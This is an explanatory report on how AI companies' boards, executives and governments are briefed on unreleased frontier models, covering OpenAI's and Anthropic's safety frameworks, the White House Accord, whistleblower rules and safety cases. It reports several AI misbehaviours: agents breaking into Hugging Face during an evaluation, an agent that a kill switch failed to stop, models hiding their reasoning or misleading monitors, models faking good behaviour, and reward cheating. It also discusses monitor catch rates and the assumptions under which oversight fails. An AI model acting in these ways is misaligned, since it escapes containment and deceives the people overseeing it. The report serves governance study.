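# How boards and governments are briefed on AI systems still in development

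## What does it mean to be briefed on an AI system still in development?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. The companies that build such models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train and test each one in private and often use it for their own projects before anyone outside the company can. Until the public gets access, it is an unreleased model. Governments also run AI programmes, some of them secret. In both cases, the people who oversee the work depend on others to tell them about it.

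A briefing is any deliberate sharing of information about a system with an overseer, whether by report, meeting, legal filing or access to the model itself. An overseer is a person or body with authority to question or halt the work: an executive, a board of directors, a regulator, a security agency or a legislature. An overseer's options after a briefing depend heavily on how far the model's development has progressed. The gap between companies' unreleased and public models is a present concern. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November, citing more than two dozen sources, that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones.

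### From the decision to train to public release

Development starts with a decision to train a model. Executives and senior researchers settle how large it will be, what data and hardware it will need, and how tightly the company will guard it. Outsiders rarely hear of the plan, and many employees may not either. The company can still change any part of the plan or drop the model altogether, and doing so costs little because it has spent little. A spokesperson told Mills that Anthropic had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

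In pre-training, the developer adjusts a very large model on vast amounts of text and code until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. The measure of progress is log-perplexity, the model's average loss on data held back from training, and lower is better. The loss on each token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs*, Pachocki stressed that it had not been obvious beforehand which abilities would appear at which value. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not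 know what they will be.

An overseer briefed during pre-training could learn that the new model predicts better than the last one and still not know what it will be able to do. Developers typically treat these prediction figures as trade secrets, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, so few overseers outside the company learn even that much. The developer can still change the data, cut the run short or abandon the model, but it cannot recover the computing time already used.

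Reinforcement learning (RL) then turns the predictor into a system that carries out tasks. The model works by trial and error, often with tools that run code or reach the internet, and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. By this stage, research, safety and security staff know the model well, but the public usually does not know it exists. Yet a model with tools can already do damage. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

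OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives an unusually full account of what a developer can still change this late. The company paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold. It isolated its training environments more strictly, extended its monitoring, and began improving its reward models (the systems that score behaviour in training) to catch more unsafe conduct. OpenAI described "great cost and delays" to its research from these measures and said that monitoring added an overhead of roughly 20% of the inference computing being monitored.

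Next the developer's own staff start to work with the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The whole company may get access, or only selected teams or the leadership, and other AI systems may use the model too. Some employees will just ask it questions, while others will give it part of a job. With the most autonomy, it works independently and makes decisions itself. This period can be long; OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before releasing it.

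During internal deployment, the developer can still restrict who uses the model, for which tasks and with what permissions, or withdraw it. Before deploying Claude Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic assessed its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, in a 24-hour review introduced for the purpose. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, the most concerning behaviour emerged only after this review, in monitored internal use. By then, Anthropic had come to use the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom to act and less human involvement than earlier models had, according to its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, which reports the model's tests and safeguards.

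A restricted release gives chosen outsiders access to a model that government testers may have already seen. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that in May 2026 the three companies joined OpenAI and Anthropic in giving the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) access to models before public release. At this stage, the terms of release are still undecided. OpenAI previewed its GPT-5.6 models to the US government in June 2026 and, at the government's request, offered them first to a small group of trusted partners, according to The National's *OpenAI acquiesces to White House AI worries about GPT 5.6* (2026).

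Once a model is released, anyone can know about it, and the public may not see the developer's safety account before then. OpenAI published its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra on the day the model launched. After release, a company that runs the model on its own servers can still tighten the safeguards or withdraw the service. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*, that Anthropic pulled two of its newest models after the Commerce Department placed an export control order on the company.

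Real projects do not strictly follow this order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company held back larger RL runs for future versions of Astra while preparing the model for release. OpenAI restarted the biggest of those runs on 28 August, six days before the launch. A board member told only that Astra was ready for customers would not have learned about the version still in training.

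### Reviewing, stopping and redirecting

AI projects have points of commitment, after which stopping or changing the project becomes much harder. Starting a large training run is one, because the company cannot recover the money it spends on computing. Wide internal use can be another once staff have built their work around the model, and so can a launch once customers have done the same. OpenAI's pause in the summer of 2026 shows that a company can still stop after passing such a point.

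An overseer may want to review the work and reach a judgement on it, stop it permanently or temporarily, or redirect it so that it continues with different safeguards, different uses or fewer users. Each of these powers requires a different mix of information, authority and time.

Review requires the most information. A reviewer needs test results, an account of how staff use the model, the right to demand more, and enough time to study it all before the decision. Anthropic's 24-hour review was short, but extra days might not have been enough. IST notes that the company was worried about long-running, networked activity, which was hard to test in advance. Some of the information a reviewer most wants does not exist until people have used the model for a while.

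People with the authority to stop work on an AI system can do so without fully understanding it. Under the rules that OpenAI published in August 2026, its monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity, even if they have not confirmed a breach. But these are employees acting under a company rule, and an outside body needs its own power over the developer. CAISI had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026, some of them on unreleased systems. However, it worked through voluntary agreements, and Tom's Hardware notes that it still lacked permanent legal standing. The information it gains from assessments does not by itself give it the power to stop a developer's work.

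To redirect a project, an overseer has to know the alternatives and speak up while the developer can still adopt one. The White House's request for a narrower launch of the GPT-5.6 preview changed who could use the models first, but came too late to affect how OpenAI had trained them. The White House had no settled procedure for making the request. An executive order that month had invited developers to submit advanced models voluntarily 30 days before release, but the government had not yet set up the framework, as Gold reported. OpenAI complied with the request and said publicly that such a process should not become the long-term default.

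### Three reasons for keeping a system hidden

The usual reason for secrecy is commercial. A developer does not want competitors to know how strong its next model is, and Pachocki conceded that publishing even a few log-perplexity values gives them a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A company keeping this kind of secret can brief a regulator or an outside expert in confidence, or tell everyone, whenever it chooses. Until it does, outsiders may not know there is anything to ask about.

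A developer may also withhold a model because it judges the model dangerous. Anthropic at first kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) could find only one precedent, OpenAI's GPT-2, and thought OpenAI had withheld that model as a general precaution against effects nobody understood. OpenAI later dropped the launch of Astra's successor after it did worse in safety tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Outsiders can know a lot about a model withheld for this reason even though they lack access to it. Anthropic, for example, published a long system card for Mythos Preview while withholding the model. The developer may go on using a model it has withheld, so withholding it does not end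 the danger. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

If a state classifies an AI system, the law determines who may be told about it. A developer can choose whom to tell about a commercial secret but has little say over a classified one. The strictest US arrangement is the special access programme, whose existence or details are known only to a restricted list of people. Legislators who are not on the list cannot ask about a programme whose name is secret, and even those on it may be unable to consult their advisers if the advisers are not listed too.

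### The argument of "AI Behind Closed Doors"

During internal deployment, a capable model is already doing real work while outsiders have little or no say. In an April 2025 paper for the research group Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues argued that this stage lacked the governance that is standard in other dangerous industries.

Stix and colleagues expect AI companies to keep their most advanced systems internal for longer, and some for as long as they are in use. They argue that AI researchers are the scarcest and most valuable labour an AI company has, so a model that could do their work might earn the company more if used internally than if sold. Releasing the model would also give competitors access to it.

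A company has less reason to make a model safe when only its own staff use it, because its reputation and sales are less directly at stake than when customers use it. Safeguards often reduce capability, which gives researchers a reason to work without them, and companies already experiment with "helpful-only" models that comply with every request, even harmful ones. An internal model may also have permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as the right to change the code that trains its successor. Stix and colleagues worry most that a model covertly pursuing its own goals could corrupt the research it is helping with, and that a few people with sole access to a very capable system could gather power unnoticed.

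They then looked at how other industries handle a hazardous product before it reaches the market, and concentrated on three cases from US law:

| Product | What the law requires before any sale |
|---|---|
| Dangerous biological agents and toxins | Registration with the health department before anyone may possess or use them, with plans for security, biosafety and incident response |
| New chemical substances | For research on small quantities, the manufacturer assesses the health risks and warns everyone exposed; for test marketing, it must satisfy the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that there is no unreasonable risk, and state the maximum quantity and number of people |
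| New pesticides | An experimental use permit from the EPA, which can refuse if the safety data fall short |

The comparison is strongest for pathogens, where mere possession needs approval, and weaker for chemicals. A manufacturer researching small quantities of a chemical can assess the risk itself without notifying the EPA. This is arguably the closest match to an AI laboratory having its own staff try a new model. But the exemption covers only substances made solely for research, so it would be hard to apply to a model that writes much of a company's code.

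There was little evidence about AI companies themselves. Stix and colleagues acknowledged a significant information gap and called their account of weaker internal safeguards speculative. Their summary, that governance of internal deployment "appears absent", also went further than their own footnotes. OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, already applied to significant agents deployed only internally, and Anthropic's mentioned employees as users. But the companies had written those rules for themselves, so the contrast with a pathogen laboratory holds in that respect. Companies have since expanded their own checks, as the Mythos review and OpenAI's monitoring show, but outside checks have lagged. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) still described external oversight as limited,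 and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) found that legal duties mainly begin when a system is released externally.

As a remedy, Stix and colleagues proposed splitting the work between two bodies. A team of employees would test each highly advanced model before internal use and write a report. An independent board, perhaps with government members for the most capable systems, would read the report and decide whether staff may use the model and, if so, which staff and for what purposes. The board would therefore be briefed before the decision and have the authority to make it. The strength of that authority would depend on who could disband or overrule the board, a point on which they refer readers to what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

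## How do executives and boards learn about unreleased models?

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic already test unreleased models and write up the results for senior people, which is the first half of the arrangement that Stix and colleagues proposed. But executives, not an independent board, make the final decision, and directors usually oversee it without having to approve it.

### From a test result to a decision at OpenAI

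OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities that could cause severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area, a model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger. In cybersecurity, for example, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened systems without human help.

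Before deploying a model that the framework covers, staff run automated tests on it and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. They submit the report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across the company. The SAG can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for more evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts or a study in a biology laboratory. Staff also write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. After reading both reports, the SAG can recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or propose stricter conditions.

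The recommendation then goes to the chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk. The SAG has little independence from the people it advises. OpenAI's leadership appoints its chair, appoints its members for one-year terms, and can make decisions without it. The framework states that the SAG has no power to "filibuster".

The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. OpenAI announced it in May 2024 and tasked it with overseeing major model releases, according to the company's update for the Paris AI summit (OpenAI, 2025). It was to become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, according to *An update on our safety & security practices* (OpenAI, 2024). The committee can review decisions and demand reports from executives, and the board can reverse a decision or order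 a different course. However, the framework does not require the board's approval before a launch, so a director who wants to prevent a release has to learn of the decision before launch day.

These rules also cover significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, and the SAG decides unclear cases. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. At the Critical level, safeguards must be in place during development, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified what they should be.

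ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called this version clearly better than the previous one, partly because it took misaligned models in internal use seriously. The same critic still thought it was not much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not set how sure it must be that a safeguard works. That gap affects the SAG directly. Two groups could read the same Safeguards Report, apply the same rule and reach opposite recommendations.

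OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second and narrower document, sets out how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. It applies to models released outside the company and, only "in some cases", to internal ones that might circumvent oversight. Its threshold for harm is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Material changes to the framework go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, again for oversight.

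According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of evaluations. It told the public the next day. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, making it the first Critical model. A company can therefore make a decision within days of a test result, and most boards meet much less often than that.

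In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but the update was late. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* on 18 August that the rewrite was under way, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* noted that much of the document dated from 2023. The April 2025 version appears to be the latest full text, so OpenAI seems to have made its first Critical designation under rules it was already replacing.

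More recent statements move the internal report to an earlier stage. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to require this. By 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*, a model needed a safety review to advance from one stage to the next. Staff may take the outcome to the SAG, and the board committee oversees the process. Under these rules, an executive would hear about a model well before its launch. A director might too, but the model can still advance without the director's consent.

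The OpenAI staff who prepare the reports have had a new chain of command since July 2026. The head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left, and the safety department moved under Mia Glaese, who now oversees both research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*. The chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the change would give safety engineers a say much earlier in decisions about models and launches. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team the same month. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Chen may be right about earlier influence, but staff who write an unwelcome report now answer to someone who is also responsible for the research it could delay.

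### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. An executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying it out. Under version 2 of the policy, this officer and the chief executive made the final decision on whether a model was safe enough to deploy. Before going ahead, they had to share the decision and the evidence for it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust is an independent body that can appoint some of Anthropic's directors, and its members have no financial stake in the company.

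Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, reorganised this system around risk reports, Anthropic's written assessments of the dangers of its models and the state of its safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these reports must also explain why Anthropic decided to continue developing and deploying its models. Executives can normally make that decision themselves and just inform the board. The one exception is a decision that rests partly on marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose, which the board and the Trust must approve.

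Two months later, version 3.2 allowed the Trust to request an outside review of a risk report and approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's (2026) log of changes. It also formally required regular briefings of the Trust. The power to approve reviewers means that a trustee who doubts a risk report no longer has to rely on the staff who wrote it, but it does not give the Trust a general veto over training or internal use.

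### What version 3.0 changed about pausing

Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy implicitly required it to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new version also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, according to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*.

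*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives Anthropic's two reasons for changing the policy. First, the old policy tied safeguards to capability thresholds, and Anthropic had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed one. Two weeks before the change, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Second, Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

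The news site Transformer headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses*. The objection is that a promise to pause matters most in a close race, when a developer is most tempted to skip safeguards, and the new promise lapses in that case. Every company in such a race could cite the others as a reason not to pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic's answer is openness, since the company can use a risk report to declare that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed.

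OpenAI has a similar clause, which lets it lower its safeguards in response to a competitor only if it has rigorously confirmed that the competitor released a dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

Reasoning about marginal risk also makes a director's job harder. Under the old policy, a director could ask whether Anthropic had met the safeguards its own rules required. Now the director may have to judge whether stopping would be worse than continuing. That depends on how capable and well protected competitors' models are, and the director cannot see the unreleased ones.

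Some readers took version 3.0 of the policy to mean that Anthropic had given up pausing. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. A director can therefore argue for a pause but cannot insist on one as a policy requirement.

Anthropic could change even the firmer rules. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. The next version of the policy extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The longer interval may have produced better evidence, but it also allowed more time between sets of results.

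### Decision rights compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the report? | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report | Staff, in risk reports |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from the SAG | Executives, including the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Must the board approve? | No, but its committee can review decisions and demand reports | Only if the decision rests partly on marginal risk, when the Trust must approve too |
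| Does internal use trigger a report? | Yes, for agents that substantially advance the frontier, and newer rules add a safety review at each stage | Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before internal use of Mythos Preview, and risk reports must justify continued development |
| Who can halt the work? | The chief executive, or the board by reversing a decision | Executives at any time, or the board and Trust by withholding approval where the policy requires it |

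Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have similar frameworks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, compares the published policies and finds capability thresholds in nine of them, including those of all three companies. Each company also committed to protecting its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.

AI companies' public safety commitments differ in what prompts a decision. xAI relies heavily on benchmark scores, which are easy for a director to check but cover only the dangers that have a test. In September 2025 Google DeepMind extended its safety reviews from public launches to some large-scale internal deployments. Meta's February 2025 framework called for stopping development if a model posed a critical risk that the company could not mitigate. These commitments reveal less about the boards, and none of them establishes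 that directors must approve a model before staff use it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and deployment for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats, and keeps them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
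- An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses the controls too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from both the internal team and the auditor.

The last two layers could change what directors learn. Directors now learn about an unreleased model mostly from the staff who built and tested it. Under the Accord, an auditor would also report to the committee, so directors could notice any differences between the two accounts. The controls also apply during training, long before launch.

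But the committee's job is to oversee and receive reports. Crowell & Moring do not list any requirement that the committee approve a model before a company trains it, uses it internally or releases it. OpenAI already had a committee with similar powers, so the main change for OpenAI is the auditor.

None of the four layers is legally enforceable. The companies joined voluntarily, and Trump called the approach "self-policing". A company that appointed a weak auditor or kept bad news from its committee would break a public promise, but the Accord itself gives regulators no power to penalize it. The Accord suggests only that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time". By contrast, breaches of California's frontier AI law, SB 53, carry penalties of up to $1 million each, according to TensorFeed.

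The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this could raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to share less with competitors than the Accord seems to encourage.

OpenAI has begun to act on the auditing commitment. In November it signed agreements with four outside evaluators and linked the agreements to the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought the agreements plausibly met the Accord, but noted that they fell short of an earlier pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees. If the Accord becomes the standard for companies, a weaker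 commitment could look sufficient.

### What staff can tell directors

Formal reports pass through several layers of management before they reach a board. An employee who thinks a report is wrong, or executives have ignored it, needs another way to reach the directors.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53. They can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a person inside the company with authority to investigate.

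Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously within the company. The company must tell the employee each month what it is doing about the report. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing. These rules make it harder for executives to hide a complaint from the board.

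A company can test and launch a model in less than a quarter, though. OpenAI launched Astra about a month after its early August tests of the model. If a company did only what the law requires, its directors might not read an employee's concern about a model until after the launch. A company can inform its directors sooner.

The companies also have internal channels for raising concerns. Anthropic lists an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for general safety concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In 2026 it added a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. At OpenAI, any employee can raise a concern about the Preparedness Framework or request a summary of a model's test results and the SAG's recommendation. The summary helps employees find out whether a concern has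 already reached the executives, although the company may withhold highly sensitive details.

David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. In the autumn of 2026, after three and a half years at the company, he resigned and explained why in an essay for The Atlantic, which thezvi quotes at length. Robinson wrote that AI companies were not "being nearly careful enough" and that new rules alone would not fix this. He wanted them to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one human mistake could not cause a disaster. As far as he knew, none of his colleagues had ever had experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

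Robinson, whose job was to write safety reports, described OpenAI's approach as reactive, with the company fixing problems after they appeared. His examples included the Hugging Face attack and a more recent case in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*. He thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but the pace inside the company made that nearly impossible, and he concluded that he could do more from outside.

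Robinson's essay is one person's judgement of a culture. It does not show that executives failed to receive a particular report or that information was withheld from the board. But Robinson signed it, and Joshua Achiam, a colleague who stayed at OpenAI, publicly called the core of his criticism "substantial and correct". In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described as a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. A court has yet to rule on that claim. thezvi thought Robinson did not go far enough, arguing that ordinary industrial safety would be inadequate for systems more intelligent than people.

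The Axios report of November 2026 suggests that such worries are more widespread. At least two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believed OpenAI and Anthropic could safely release their most powerful internal models. In internal tests, these models had been difficult or even impossible to contain, and some had hidden their reasoning or given the people monitoring them a misleading account of it. If this is true, better reporting lines cannot solve the problem for executives, because the staff who brief them may have been misled about what a model was doing.

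Some sources thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Another option under discussion was to keep future frontier models for internal use and offer the public only products built on them. Internal reports would then matter even more, because no public launch of the model itself would force a decision.

Several employees also told Mills that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and some feared the executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company's responsibility began in training and covered its own use of models, and that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us".

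Most of the sources are unnamed, so readers cannot tell how many worked at each company, how senior they were or which models they had seen. Worried people may also be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Two dozen sources are enough to establish serious disagreement inside the companies, but not how many employees share the concern or what the directors had been told. Employees may think executives are out of touch because warnings never reached the executives, or because the executives read the warnings and decided to go ahead. Better reporting channels would help in the first case, but in the second, someone above the executives would have to be willing to overrule them.

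## What do risk reports and safety cases tell their readers?

Staff who brief an executive or a board on an unreleased model have to turn many test results into something their readers can act on. They can list their findings, or they can argue for a conclusion and show what it depends on, as a safety case does. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI companies did.

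*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, including inside the company. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) say the explanation should organise the evidence so that a reader can follow the reasoning and contest it. It need not be a formal proof, though they note that some industries use "safety case" for a higher standard of proof.

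### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants its engineers to use an unreleased coding agent, a model that writes and edits software on its own. (The figures in this example are invented.) The safety case opens with a claim, which should be narrow enough to check. Here the claim is that the agent can work on the company's product code for the next three months without getting a deliberate flaw into software the company runs. The claim does not cover work on the code that trains the company's models.

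The argument connects the claim to the evidence. Delaney and colleagues recommend asking whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm and hide it. The company admits that its agent is skilled enough to plant a flaw, but argues that the agent shows no inclination to do so and that an automated monitor and a human reviewer would catch it if it tried.

Staff looked for evidence on motive by putting the agent in test settings where nobody seemed to be watching, and it behaved well. They looked for evidence on opportunity by writing flawed code themselves and submitting it to both checks. The monitor caught 95% of the flaws in one test, and human reviewers caught 60% in another. The company multiplied the two miss rates (0.05 × 0.40 = 0.02) and concluded that 2% of deliberate flaws would get past both.

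That figure depends on assumptions, which the company should state in the safety case. The first is that the two checks are independent, so a reviewer is as likely to spot a flaw the monitor missed as any other flaw. If the reviewer always misses the flaws that the monitor misses, 5% get through. The second assumption is that staff will withdraw the agent the first time they catch it. If they do, the chance that it ever succeeds stays at 2%, because its first attempt has to succeed. If they keep using it after every alarm and it tries 50 times, the chance that at least one flaw gets through is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

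Finally, the company lists the conditions that would void the case: a more capable version of the agent, access to the training code, a real attempt at sabotage, or a retest in which the monitor catches less than 90%. An executive who cannot judge the monitor's quality can still use this list, for example by approving the agent for product code but insisting on a new case before anyone connects it to the training code.

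Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from a lack of means to weaken first, because models keep getting more capable. Arguments from opportunity hold up best when people regularly attack the controls to see if they fail. Delaney and colleagues think motive will matter most in the long run, since controls alone would be a weak defence against a powerful model that wanted to do harm. But motive is hard to measure because models sometimes fake good behaviour, so the researchers want evidence on means, opportunity and motive.

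In a safety case, the developer should argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what publicly available AI systems already pose. The developer does not have to show that the risk is zero. An overseer can at least examine publicly available systems, unlike competitors' unreleased models.

A system card, by contrast, usually appears at release and need not include an argument that any particular use is safe. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model six weeks later, on 7 April. By then, readers of the system card could no longer influence whether Anthropic's staff started using the model.

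### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, ask for a written argument of this kind before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that the rule also covers starting a run. Even so, the document would come after pre-training, which the developer would already have paid for.

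OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The documentation would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it.

The developer should explain how its training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, because a model that earns rewards by cheating can learn to cheat more. OpenAI wants people and AI agents to find and repair faulty tasks, and it wants developers to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should also not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model penalised for bad thoughts could learn to hide them from the people monitoring it. Delaney and colleagues count at least two incidents in which Anthropic accidentally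 trained against models' reasoning, affecting Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

To contain the model, the developer should put several layers of isolation around it, keep attacking those layers to find gaps, and store records of what agents did in a form nobody can alter. To monitor the model, the developer should catch as much of the known kinds of misbehaviour as possible and send urgent alerts to a person on call. If nobody acknowledges one in time, the run should pause automatically.

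The operational rules matter more to an overseer. As 卜 describes them, another member of staff writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the safety case and assesses the risk separately, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee gets access to the documents, and auditors get enough access to verify them. If staff find something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, they must immediately start a plan to pause every affected run.

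These reviewers have more power than the Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise on launches. One unconvinced reviewer could stop a training run. But all the reviewers with a veto are executives, and OpenAI gave the committee access to the case but no vote.

The guidelines also covered only RL training, not internal or external deployment, as the Indian Express noted. The coding agent in the example above would therefore fall outside them once training ended. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases as a working process, and its stage-by-stage safety reviews cover deployment too. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure how the model will behave, and more on the model's own good behaviour as access widens. In Delaney and colleagues' terms, the argument shifts from opportunity towards motive.

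### Anthropic's risk report of August 2026

Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest public examples of this kind of argument. The practice began with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic judged that risk "very low but not negligible", and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed.

Anthropic published a much broader report on 14 August 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026). According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the report ran to 186 pages and disclosed two successors to Claude Mythos 5, called Model 1 and Model 2, that the public could not use. Model 2 was the more capable, and staff were already using it heavily to write software and automate engineering. Anthropic considered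 Model 2 a "noticeable improvement" but a smaller advance than Mythos Preview had been.

The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) focuses on Mythos 5 and Model 2 and is structured much like a safety case. Anthropic makes eight numbered claims, the first of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Claims 2 to 4 concern what the models are inclined to do: known misalignment would do little harm, severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts would do little harm in expectation.

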